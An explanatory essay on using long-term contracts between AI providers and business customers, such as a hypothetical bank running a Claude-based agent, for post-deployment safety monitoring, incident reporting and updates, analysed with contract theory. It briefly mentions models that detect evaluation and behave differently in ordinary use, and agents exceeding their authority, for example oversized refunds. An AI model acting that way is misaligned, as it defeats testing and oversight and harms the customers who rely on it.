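# Long-term contracts between AI providers and business customers as a means of safety monitoring

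## How businesses buy AI models and what is monitored after deployment

Under a long-term contract, an AI provider sells a business customer months or years of access to a model the provider has developed. The customer, which the law often calls a deployer, uses the model for its own work or in a product it sells. The two stay in contact for as long as the customer keeps buying, and they could use that contact for safety work as well as billing. They could monitor how the model behaves in use, share news of accidents, and change or withdraw a model that causes trouble.

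Most of these customers buy a general-purpose model, which the provider sells to many customers for many uses, most of them not known to it in advance. The customer's software sends the model a text (the prompt), the model returns an answer, and the customer typically pays by volume. The trade has grown quickly. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

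### A bank and its suppliers

A hypothetical bank wants an agent for customer service. An agent is a model that can act through other software as well as write. The bank's agent answers questions about fees, looks up transactions, freezes lost cards and refunds charges of up to $50. A systems integrator, a firm that connects new software to a company's existing systems, builds the agent on Claude. The bank buys Claude through Bedrock, the service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers. The contract terms and data rules below are real.

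Businesses commonly buy AI models through cloud companies. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Under these distribution deals, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. The fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025, as calculated in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

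The bank has at least three supplier contracts. Under its customer agreement with AWS, the bank is responsible for everything done under its account, by employees or strangers, with or without its approval, unless AWS's own breach was the cause. It also has a contract with Anthropic, although AWS sends the bill. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude and reproduces Anthropic's standard terms, the published contract that applies unless the customer negotiates another. The August 2025 version requires the bank to answer reasonable questions about its use of the model and to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has broken into its account.

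The third contract is between the bank and the integrator. In *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown advises companies to specify in this contract who monitors the agent and who may suspend it, and to secure access to the agent's logs, the record of its decisions and the model version behind each decision. This advice is not evidence of the terms banks actually sign.

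Within the chain, the account holder who chats with the agent has a contract only with the bank. Anthropic's terms affect this person only through the bank, which must, for example, warn its users that the model's factual statements may be false.

What each party can see does not follow from who has a contract with whom. On Bedrock, AWS runs a copy of the provider's software in accounts that the provider cannot enter, so Anthropic sees no prompts, answers or logs, as AWS's *Data protection* explains. AWS can see some of them. It stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic's most capable generally available models, for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what automated filters flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and AWS's *Data retention*. Some customers are exempt because they have zero data retention, under which the service discards prompts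 and answers once it has processed a request. For the bank on this route, the picture is roughly this:

| Party | Prompts and answers | Account data (logins, volume, payments) | Outcomes in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (provider) | None | At least the payments AWS passes on | Only what others report |
| AWS (cloud) | Up to 30 days' worth for the most capable Claude models | Yes | Only what others report |
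| Integrator | What the bank lets it see while it builds or runs the agent | The parts it works in | Test results, and business figures if its fee depends on them |
| Bank | All, if it keeps logs | Its own | Refunds, losses, complaints, fraud |
| Account holder | Own conversation | None | What happened to their own money |

If the bank instead buys Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, Microsoft sends the bill but Anthropic runs the model and handles the data, as Microsoft confirms. Anthropic's safety systems can flag a conversation and keep it for Anthropic's staff to review, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. For OpenAI's models on the same service, Microsoft itself looks for abuse, and OpenAI does not receive the prompts.

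The rules also change. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep and review their traffic. AWS has since taken over the review. Some banks seem to care about such details. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit who said a client, a big Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how the arrangement handles data, though this is a single anonymous remark.

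### Monitoring, incident reporting and updating

Three tasks remain once the agent is live.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. The paper, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation after three workshops and a review of 87 papers, sorts monitoring into six kinds. For the bank, these mean checking whether the agent still does its job, whether the service stays up, whether people understand it and get good answers, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society at large.

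Incident reporting means telling another party about an event in which a model's use, failure or own action caused harm or nearly did. Reports can travel in both directions. For example, the bank might tell Anthropic that the agent read one customer's balance out to another, or Anthropic might tell the bank about a newly discovered trick that makes Claude ignore its instructions. Practice is unsettled, and participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were still asking what a company should report up the supply chain, what it should report down, and how.

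Updating covers every change to the running system, including its withdrawal. The provider can retrain the model or change the filters around it, its hidden instructions, or the rule that decides which model answers each request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for such changes when they alter the system's behaviour without public notice. It gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions. The bank also updates the system when it rewrites the agent's instructions or raises the refund limit. Updates are the usual way to fix a problem after an incident, but they can also cause new incidents.

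### What can go wrong at the bank

Four kinds of trouble matter here, and they leave different traces.

Outsiders can misuse a model with stolen credentials. For example, if a programmer leaves a bank's access key in public code, a stranger can use it to write malware at the bank's expense. The bank may notice only an unusual bill. Whoever processes the prompts can notice much more, because requests for malware look very different from questions about overdraft fees.

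Insiders can misuse a model they are authorized to use. For example, a bank employee might ask the model for letters that will trick the bank's customers out of their savings. The login is valid, and the bank bought the model partly to write to customers. The bank can judge the request better than the AI provider can, because it knows the employee's job and can ask what the letters were for.

An AI agent can exceed its instructions without anyone intending harm, for example by refunding $500 when its limit is $50, or by opening a stranger's file to answer a question. An agent also exceeds its instructions when an account holder talks it into an oversized refund. This differs from a break-in because the person uses their own account rather than stolen credentials. Mayer Brown recommends continual checks that an agent stays within its authority, and a process that names who can suspend it,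 narrow its powers or restore an earlier version.

The quality of the agent's work may decline, perhaps because the provider changed the model or because the bank changed its fees without giving the agent the new ones. The signs are statistical: the agent finishes fewer tasks, hands more of them to staff, or leaves more work for staff to redo.

The bank can report a falling completion rate to Anthropic without sharing any conversations. Misuse is harder to recognise from counts alone. A person or a machine usually has to read the prompts, so checking for misuse is much more likely to conflict with the bank's duty of confidentiality than checking for declining quality.

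### Why testing before release is not enough

Providers test their models before release, and the bank will test its agent before launch. These tests cannot detect problems that lie outside the model, such as a stolen key. They can also miss rare failures of the model itself, because the number of test conversations is limited. Suppose the bank runs *n* test conversations and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays above 5% for every *p* below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean conversations therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 150 failures a day at 50,000 conversations a day.

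The calculation also makes the test look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Rao and colleagues point out that most testing happens in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. In medicine, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), clinicians and patients also adapt their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model, so real use becomes less like the questions in the test set.

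A provider also cannot test a combination of model and tools that does not exist yet. The refund tool belongs to the bank, and Claude can misuse it only after the integrator connects the two. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge the methods for anticipating misuse to be immature because what an advanced model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it.

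The model in service may also no longer be the one that passed testing. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one described in the safety documents. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. The study used only public information, so a bank with a negotiated contract may be able to find out more.

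### Patterns and consequences

A gang with API keys stolen from forty businesses could send one fragment of a fraud through each. Each business would see only a few unremarkable requests, and only a company that processes the traffic of all forty could put the fragments together. Other harms are hard to detect from traffic alone. If a bank's AI agent politely and fluently tells a widow that closing her late husband's account is free when it isn't, a reviewer who sees only the traffic would think it a good answer. The reviewer would need the bank's price list to know that the answer is false, and the widow's complaint to know that it cost her money.

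Providers can see patterns across customers, while customers can see the consequences of using a model. Studies of monitoring describe a similar division. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya find that providers may lack data on how their models perform in use, while the companies that build applications have this data but may be unable to share it because of privacy and competition. They suggest that application companies collect the information and providers combine it. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* proposes that developers track model drift while hospitals monitor clinical safety, and warns that keeping data in separate stores may limit both. These proposals draw on workshops and practice, but they don't measure how many more incidents the two sides would catch together.

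Cloud resale complicates the division. On Bedrock, AWS has the view across customers, but only within its own platform. Anthropic sees traffic from its direct customers and from those who use Foundry. If the gang spread its forty keys across all these routes, no single company would see all the fragments.

### Long contracts and long relationships

The bank could buy from Anthropic for ten years without ever being bound for longer than a month, either by renewing repeatedly or by simply continuing to buy, and either side could end the relationship at short notice. A long contract instead binds the bank for a fixed term. The bank signs an order form, which adds its price, term and minimum spending to the standard terms, and it cannot leave during the lock-in period without paying the amount it committed to spend.

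The default terms create the second kind. Anthropic's 2025 terms on Bedrock run until either party ends them. The bank may end them at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. On Foundry, the bank pays monthly for what it has used, with no commitment. Reuters reports that customers who pay by use brought in about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, although a customer who pays by use may also have committed to a minimum spend.

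Some firm commitments exist, often with the cloud company. Customers who have promised Microsoft a certain amount of spending can count their use of Claude towards it, as Verdict notes. A bank with such a commitment is tied to Microsoft but may be free to replace Claude with another model bought through Microsoft. Anthropic has also committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times. Long relationships with business customers are still mostly a forecast, since few organisations were spending heavily with Anthropic even a year earlier.

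A fixed-term contract gives both sides time to build shared monitoring and a place to write down their duties, but a bank that learns halfway through that its provider hid an incident cannot simply leave. If the bank can leave at any renewal, the provider may keep promises that no court could readily enforce, because it wants to keep the business. Economists call such arrangements relational contracts. That incentive depends on the bank being able to leave. Mayer Brown warns that much of the knowledge of how an agent works may be in prompts, settings and test sets that the customer does not have when its contract with the integrator ends. A bank with no lock-in period may therefore still be unable to run its agent without the people who built it.

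## Economic theory: when repeated dealings keep a safety promise

A court can enforce a promise only if the parties wrote it down clearly enough and can later prove a breach. Promises about safety monitoring often meet neither condition. In the simplest version of the bank's arrangement, the bank buys directly from the provider, and the provider checks the bank's traffic for misuse and malfunction. The bank's lawyers could add a clause requiring the provider to monitor diligently.

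The bank would then have to find out whether the provider was diligent, for example whether it gave reviewers enough hours, tuned its filters well and had someone reading alerts at weekends. The bank cannot easily observe this work because it happens inside another company. Results are a poor substitute, because a quarter without alerts may mean that nobody misused the model or that nobody looked. If the bank paid a fee per alert, it would probably get more alerts without better monitoring.

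The parties also cannot list every risk in advance, because neither knows what next year's model will be able to do or what tricks attackers will find. Listing the known threats helps a little, but a provider could address only those.

A judge would also struggle to tell whether a fraudulent letter got through because the filter was badly set or just by chance. A filter strict enough to catch every such letter would block many honest ones, so a single miss is weak evidence of a bad setting, and most of the other evidence is on the provider's computers.

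Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. The article *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* distinguishes actions that nobody else can observe from actions and circumstances that the parties cannot describe and prove to a court. Monitoring has both problems. One response is to agree in advance who will decide if something unforeseen happens. Economists call this allocating control rights, and UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) describes it as a central idea of Hart's work. The right to suspend its agent at any hour is valuable to the bank because it covers events that nobody thought to list in the contract.

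Theorists have disputed how solid this framework is. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, points to a tension between assuming that the parties are rational and assuming that costs prevent them from writing a full contract. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) answers such criticism with a model meant to make the idea rigorous. The dispute matters less for monitoring than for some other contracts, because hidden effort alone would keep a court from enforcing diligence.

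### Promises without a court

Businesses have long managed without complete contracts. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly from manufacturers with plants in Wisconsin. Buyers and sellers routinely did business after exchanging forms whose small print conflicted, and they rarely sued each other. One packaging maker found that about three quarters of the 1953 orders it sampled had no agreed terms or no binding contract. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel if they covered the seller's main expenses.

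Other pressures did much to make sellers keep their promises. Salesmen had to face angry customers, some buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' managers, and word of bad service spread at trade meetings. Above all, sellers wanted the next order. Macaulay called these findings preliminary and warned that the sample might be biased.

Macaulay explains that manufacturers could do without detailed contracts partly because their products were standard or had precise specifications, and the buyer could usually test them. This explanation does not apply to AI monitoring, because a bank cannot test whether somebody checked its traffic last night. The bank therefore has to rely more on the prospect of repeat business to make the provider keep its promise, even though it has less information about whether the provider did so.

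Economists later modelled this prospect. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) compares relational contracts with formal ones. A formal contract is limited to terms that the parties can specify beforehand and a third party can verify afterwards. A relational contract can also depend on things that only the two parties see. For example, the bank may know that a warning came three weeks late and that the provider's staff gave evasive answers, even if it could never prove a breach.

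But wanting the next order won't keep a seller honest if that order brings no profit. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that no court enforces contracts and that customers share all information freely, so a seller who cheats one customer loses them all. Even so, sellers cheat if the price only just covers their costs, because they have no future profit to lose. The price must exceed the costs that a seller could recover by leaving the business, and by enough to outweigh the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". If a bank bargains away its provider's whole margin, it also removes the provider's reason to keep an unenforceable promise.

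### The basic condition

Suppose the provider earns a margin *v* from the bank in each period, after paying *c* for monitoring. If it skips monitoring for one period, it keeps *c* as well. The bank discovers the lapse with probability *q* and then leaves for good. The discount factor *β*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of money due next period.

A provider that always monitors earns *v* now, *βv* next period, *β*²*v* after that, and so on, which adds up to *v*/(1 − *β*). A provider that skips one period earns *v* + *c* now, but has only a 1 − *q* chance of keeping the future business, which is worth *βv*/(1 − *β*). Subtracting one total from the other shows that monitoring pays if

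*qβv*/(1 − *β*) ≥ *c*.

The left side is the future profit the provider expects to lose by lapsing, and the right side is what it saves. In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Malcomson (2010) derives a more general version in which the supplier's discounted future gain must be at least the cost of keeping the promise divided by the chance of detection. Setting the buyer's voluntary bonus to zero in that version gives the condition above.

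Suppose *v* = 10, *c* = 3 and *β* = 0.9, so the future business is worth 90. If the bank has a 5% chance of discovering a lapse, the provider would save 3 by not monitoring but expect to lose 4.5, so it keeps monitoring. At 3%, the expected loss falls to 2.7 and the provider does better by stopping. Keeping the promise stops being worthwhile for the provider when the chance of discovery falls below about 3.3%.

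The margin and the discount factor matter as much. With *q* back at 5%, a bank that negotiates the margin down from 10 to 6 cuts the expected loss to 2.7, and the promise fails again. The discount factor, *β*, also covers the chance that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) describes it as reflecting both time preferences and the inherent stability of the relationship. If the bank plans to switch to whichever model is best next year, *β* might be 0.8. With the margin at 10, the expected loss is then only 2, however well the provider has behaved.

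Detection is probably the weakest part for AI. A bank will notice a sharp decline in its agent's work, but it is unlikely to learn that the provider has stopped looking for fraud against other banks' customers. So *q* differs by type of failure, and a provider could have good reason to monitor quality but little reason to monitor misuse.

The bank can strengthen the incentive with a reward. In Malcomson's model, the buyer may pay a voluntary bonus after good service, and it does so if it values the relationship enough. The incentive then depends on the parties' joint future gain. Suppose the bank gains 5 per period by staying with this provider instead of using its next-best supplier. The joint gain is 15, so even at *q* = 3% the left side is 0.03 × 0.9 × 15/0.1 = 4.05, which is more than 3. A bonus of 2 per period would keep the provider monitoring, and the bank would rather pay it than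 lose the relationship. In practice, the reward might be a new project for a provider that has been candid about its failures.

This assumes that the bank would really leave, even though leaving would hurt it too. After a lapse, the provider could apologise and offer a fresh start, and both might be better off if the bank accepted. If the provider expects this, the threat no longer deters it. Fahn and colleagues describe a solution from Jonathan Levin's 2003 work. The parties keep trading, but on terms that leave the offender no better off than if the relationship had ended. Instead of leaving, the bank would demand a steep discount, and it would not want to waive the discount because it profits from it.

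Malcomson discusses a 2004 experiment by Brown and colleagues that gives some support to the general idea. Participants playing buyers named a payment and a level of performance. When nobody enforced the deal, repeated dealings led to far better performance than one-off deals, though still worse than when the experimenters enforced it. The freedom to end the relationship was important to this result. Performance also stayed above the minimum in the final round, which the pure theory does not predict. Malcomson notes that an experiment of a few hours cannot show how long such goodwill lasts.

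### What a lock-in period changes

The calculation assumes that the bank can leave as soon as it discovers a lapse, but a lock-in period delays its departure. If the bank cannot leave until *T* periods after the lapse, the provider keeps earning its margin until then and loses only the later profit. The left side of the condition becomes *qβ^T v*/(1 − *β*), and *T* = 1 gives the original condition.

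Once the provider knows that the bank will leave at the end of the term, it also has no reason to monitor in the remaining periods, so it saves *c* in each. The last column below subtracts this saving. The other numbers are as before, with *q* = 5%, so the provider keeps monitoring only if the figure in the last column is at least 3.

| Periods until the bank can leave | Expected loss from a lapse | Expected loss if the provider stops monitoring once found out |
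|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 2.49 |

Under the simple formula, the provider keeps its promise when the lock-in lasts four periods but breaks it when the lock-in lasts five. If the provider would give up on monitoring once the bank found it out, it breaks the promise even at four. The temptation to break the promise is greatest just after signing and shrinks as renewal approaches. Klein and Leffler similarly conclude that cheating on ordinary goods is less of a problem the sooner customers buy again.

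The contract could let the bank leave early over a safety lapse, which brings the expected loss back to 4.5. But if the provider denies the lapse, the bank must prove it, and the bank was relying on the relationship because lapses are hard to prove. The exit right works better if it depends on something a court can check, such as a missed deadline for an incident notice or a refusal to admit an auditor. Alternatively, the bank could keep the right to leave without giving a reason.

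*Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) gives a general reason for such flexibility. When a court cannot verify some part of performance, it is often best to leave other parts out of the contract, even those the court could verify. Minimum spending is easy to verify, but fixing it in the contract stops the bank from responding to poor monitoring by buying less. A threat to buy less is easier to believe than a threat to leave because it is milder.

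### The case for long terms

A long contract with fixed prices protects what the bank invests in working with one provider, including what it invests in safety. The bank may spend heavily on connecting the provider's model to its systems, training staff and building a shared tool that sends suspicious conversations to both companies. Much of this would be worthless with another provider. Once the bank has paid for it, the provider can raise its prices, knowing that the bank would accept a large increase rather than start again elsewhere. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) studied this kind of opportunism, which economists now call hold-up. If the bank foresees it and has no long contract to prevent it, it may never build the shared tool.

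The provider faces the same risk if it builds special filters for the bank. It might build them only if the bank commits to buying enough to cover the cost.

Such investments can also make the promise easier to keep. In Malcomson's analysis, a worthwhile investment makes an informal promise harder to sustain only if it makes good service more expensive, makes quality harder to check or improves what the supplier gets after breaking its word. A shared monitoring tool should make quality easier to check. In the example with a five-period lock-in, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to a little over 6% would restore the incentive to keep the promise, even by the stricter calculation in the last column. So a long contract that pays for better detection could be safer than a short one that doesn't.

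Much depends on whether a long contract produces the investment. In the standard example, General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy car bodies exclusively from Fisher Body for ten years, at variable cost plus 17.6%, as Malcomson recounts. The deal worked well until 1924. By then General Motors was buying so many bodies that the markup had become a burden, and Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' factories. General Motors eventually took over Fisher. Economists still dispute why, but the ten-year term clearly did not produce the investment General Motors wanted.

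A contract can also separate the two protections, holding the provider to its prices for five years while allowing the bank to leave after one. If the provider has built something specially for the bank, the bank can pay a leaving fee equal to the part of the building cost that the provider has not yet recovered. The fee protects the provider's investment without forcing the bank to pay for years of a service it no longer trusts. The Japanese manufacturers in Malcomson's review instead typically signed basic agreements for one year and extended them unless someone objected.

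### The customer's promises

The bank makes promises too, which may include reporting incidents, answering questions about its use of the model and acting on warnings. But it also has reasons not to report incidents. A report might expose confidential conversations or give the provider evidence for a later dispute over who caused the loss. The provider might also suspend the agent on a busy day. Much of the benefit of a report goes to the provider's other customers.

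The same arithmetic applies to the bank's decision to report an incident. Suppose reporting costs the bank 4, the relationship is worth 5 per period to it, and the provider has a 5% chance of discovering a hidden incident. The expected loss from hiding it is 0.05 × 0.9 × 5/0.1 = 2.25, which is less than 4, so the bank keeps quiet. The calculation is generous in assuming that the provider would drop a paying customer over a hidden incident. On Bedrock, where Anthropic sees no prompts, its chance of discovering one may be close to zero.

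Lowering the bank's cost of reporting looks more promising than threatening the bank. If the provider agrees not to raise prices or suspend the account merely because the bank has reported a problem, and the cost of reporting falls to 2, the bank reports. The assurance could not be absolute, because the provider would need to keep the power to suspend a dangerous agent.

This is in tension with the argument against lock-in. A bank that can switch easily puts more pressure on its provider, but it also has less to lose if the provider catches it hiding something. The bank's statements about its alternatives may also be unreliable. In the model from *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), a buyer with the bargaining power wants to seem more dependent on the relationship than it is, so that the other side believes its promises of future payment, which it may then break.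 If the other side has the bargaining power, the buyer exaggerates its alternatives to get better terms.

### From informal dealing to formal terms

Companies can learn about each other by starting small. The bank might run a pilot in which the agent only answers questions about fees, and see how the provider handles a few minor incidents before letting the agent issue refunds. Starting small also discourages cheating where new partners are easy to find. Fahn and colleagues summarise work by Ghosh and Ray in which relationships begin with little cooperation and become more valuable over time, so anyone who breaks a promise must repeat the unproductive early stage with someone else.

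Ganglmair, Klix and Shin (2025), in *Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions*, study when to add formal terms. In their model, two partners deal with each other a known number of times, and in each period each chooses to work, loaf or shirk. If they are patient enough, they work in the early periods, because anyone who slacks faces shirking from then on. In the last period they loaf, because slacking can no longer be punished later. A contract that restricts their choices only in the late stages can keep them working to the end. A stricter contract that prescribes full effort in those stages, whatever happened before, does worse because it removes the punishment for slacking early on, and early cooperation collapses.

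The model describes two equal partners, such as firms in a research alliance. A bank buying from an AI company is in a different position, but the two face the same problem when their relationship ends. Once the bank has given notice, both sides know when the last period is. Klein and Leffler show that a known final date can undo the promise well before that date. Good behaviour in the last period earns no reward, so the seller will cheat then. Good behaviour in the period before it therefore earns no reward either, and so on back to the start. The promise can survive if customers know only that the relationship will end at some point. Formal duties, such as monitoring until the last request and handing over the logs, may therefore be most useful for the wind-down.

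Formal terms can also help earlier. Suppose a contract requires the provider to keep certain records and send the bank a monthly report, and this work makes up 1 of the 3 that monitoring costs. A lapse in the rest then saves the provider only 2. At a 3% chance of discovery, the expected loss from a lapse is 2.7, so the promise that failed before now holds.

But better formal terms can weaken the informal part. Fahn and colleagues explain this with a 1994 result by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy. If the formal contract works fairly well on its own, the parties can fall back on it after trust breaks down, so both have less to lose. Suppose the monthly reports are good enough that the bank would keep a provider it no longer trusts, at a margin of 6 instead of 10. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss from a lapse falls to 0.05 × 0.9 × 4/0.1 = 1.8. This is less than the 2 that the lapse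 saves, so the provider no longer has enough reason to keep its promise, and the bank gets little beyond the reports.

Which effect is stronger depends on the service. MacLeod compares courts, relationships and reputation, and finds that the efficiency of informal enforcement depends heavily on what the parties are trading, and that better law can often increase output.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

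So far, the bank has cared about every lapse, but it has much less reason to care if the victims are strangers. Suppose a bank employee uses the model to write letters that defraud pensioners at other banks, and the provider misses it because it has stopped monitoring. The pensioners lose 50. Monitoring would have cost 3, so it would have been well worth it for everyone taken together. But the bank loses nothing and won't leave, so the provider's expected loss from not monitoring is zero.

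Worse, repeated dealings can also sustain silence about safety failures. Suppose the bank and the provider each save 1 per period by not publicising the other's failures. With *β* = 0.9, the future savings are worth 0.9 × 1/0.1 = 9 to each of them. Neither will speak out unless it gains more than 9 by doing so, and this threshold rises the longer they expect to work together. Baldenius and Glover make the related point that employees who share a bonus pool can credibly make side deals that undermine its incentives if they work together repeatedly. An AI provider and its customer don't share an employer, but in both cases the deal harms someone outside it.

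How serious this is depends on who bears the loss. The bank pays for an oversized refund and will want an explanation. If the agent misinforms an account holder about a fee, the account holder may complain, which gives the bank some reason to pursue the matter. The pensioners may never find out that a model was involved.

The two companies' concern for their reputations is a better safeguard against failures that come to light by themselves, such as a public outage or a leak of customer data, than against failures they can hide. A provider could lose many customers at once in a scandal, which would raise the stakes far above the margin on a single account, but only if somebody learns what happened and whose model it was. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the damage from poor quality falls on the whole industry, and each firm has less reason to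 maintain its own quality. Someone who gets a bad answer from a bank's AI agent usually doesn't know who developed the model. If the bank and the provider also agree to keep quiet, they suppress the information that their reputations depend on.

Liability also lets outsiders deter lapses. If victims had a 5% chance of winning damages of 60, a lapse would cost the provider 3 in expectation, which would just match the saving even if the bank never complained. If the bank does care, a smaller threat is enough. At a 3% chance of discovery, the condition falls short by 0.3, and a 0.5% chance of paying the same damages would close the gap.

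In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of liability for AI developers. Under negligence, victims can claim if a developer failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan would also let a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety or acted much as a human criminal might. This would help victims who cannot observe how the provider works internally.

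According to the same article, however, liability has a serious drawback because fear of it can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In the example, suppose an internal investigation would leave a written record that raised the victims' chance of winning from 5% to 10%. The provider would then expect to pay 3 more if it investigated. Damages can make a provider more careful about dangers it already knows but less willing to look for new ones or tell the bank about them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate by itself and calls for regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

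## Formal models of a general-purpose supplier with many business customers

The models so far assume a provider with a single customer. A provider of a general-purpose model sells to thousands of customers, and much of its safety work, such as training the model or running a misuse filter, serves all of them at once. This changes which side does the work when either could do it. It also means that many customers' weak threats to leave may add up to a strong one.

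### The fine-tuning game

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a product that two companies build in turn. A "generalist" (here, the provider) develops the technology, and a "specialist" (here, the bank) adapts it. Fine-tuning usually means training an existing AI model further on specialised data, but the game covers any work that adapts a general product to one field.

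The companies move in this order:

1. They agree on how to split the revenue. The provider will get a share *s*, and the bank the rest.
2. The provider invests and brings the product to quality *x*.
3. The bank sees the result and adds a further improvement *y*.

The finished product then earns revenue equal to its quality, *x* + *y*. If the companies cannot agree on a split, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, the provider's work costs *c*₀*x*² and the bank's costs *c*₁*y*², so each further improvement costs more than the last. Their profits are

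provider: *s*(*x* + *y*) − *c*₀*x*²

bank: (1 − *s*)(*x* + *y*) − *c*₁*y*².

The solution starts from the last move, the bank's decision, when *x* is already fixed. At the margin, each unit of improvement brings the bank 1 − *s* and costs it 2*c*₁*y*, so the bank chooses *y* = (1 − *s*)/(2*c*₁). This amount does not depend on *x*, so the provider cannot get more work out of the bank by doing less itself. By the same marginal reasoning, the provider chooses *x* = *s*/(2*c*₀).

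Suppose both cost factors are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each then improves the product by 0.25, so the quality and the revenue are both 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875. A single owner of both companies would set both improvements to 0.5 and make a total profit of 0.5 instead of 0.375. Separate companies improve the product less because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue it adds.

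The revenue split depends on the bargain. If the bank can improve the product at half the provider's cost (*c*₁ = 0.5), even a provider that could dictate the terms would take only two thirds of the revenue. Each side would then improve the product by a third, and the provider would earn 0.33. If the provider took all the revenue, the bank would add nothing and the provider would earn only 0.25. But if the bank's costs are at least as high as the provider's, a provider that could dictate the terms would take all the revenue.

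When bargaining power is more equal, the split depends on what the bargain is meant to achieve. The split that maximises total profit gives the provider *c*₁/(*c*₀ + *c*₁), or one third in this example, so the company with the lower costs gets more. Laufer and colleagues also work out splits that favour the worse-off company or maximise the product of the two profits. They propose these as ways to divide the gains, and do not claim that companies actually bargain this way.

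### Which customers do their own work

With these cost formulas, the bank always makes some improvement, because the first small one costs almost nothing. Real adaptation often also has a fixed cost, such as legal review. Assuming that the bank's profit has a single peak as it invests more, Laufer and colleagues show that two comparisons, both made before the bank has improved anything, usually determine what it does.

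| | Revenue share covers the fixed cost | Revenue share does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| First improvement pays for itself | Contributes | Contributes or abstains |
| First improvement does not pay | Free-rides | Abstains |

A contributor improves the product, a free-rider uses it as it comes, and an abstainer does without it.

With an equal split and a provider investment of 0.25, the unimproved product brings the bank 0.125, and each further unit of quality would bring it 0.5. If even the first improvement costs more than 0.5 per unit, the bank free-rides as long as its fixed cost is below 0.125 and abstains if it is higher. If improvements start out cheap, as in the formulas above, the most profitable improvement adds 0.0625 to the bank's profit, so the bank contributes as long as its fixed cost is below 0.1875. If the fixed cost is between 0.125 and 0.1875, the product is worth adopting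 only because the bank can improve it.

A bank that logs its agent's conversations and tests them every week might be a contributor to monitoring, while a customer that relies on the provider's filters would be a free-rider. Free-riding in this sense can be reasonable for a small firm with a simple use.

The game can also include many specialists, each in its own field. With *n* of them on the same split, the provider's investment becomes *ns*/(2*c*₀), because one improvement earns revenue in every field. On an equal split, going from one customer to ten raises this investment from 0.25 to 2.5, while each customer still adds only 0.25. The provider then accounts for about 91% of the quality of each finished product. The investment grows more slowly if costs rise more steeply. With cubic costs, a hundred customers would increase it only tenfold.

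Each customer also has less bargaining power when the provider has more of them. If one of a hundred customers leaves, the provider loses only that customer's revenue, whereas losing its sole customer would leave it with no product to sell.

### When a weak safety rule makes the product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a regulator to the game. In the simplest version, the companies invest only in safety, and a safer product earns more. Before they invest, the regulator sets a minimum safety level for the provider's model, the finished product, or both. If either company would lose money by complying, it withdraws and neither earns anything.

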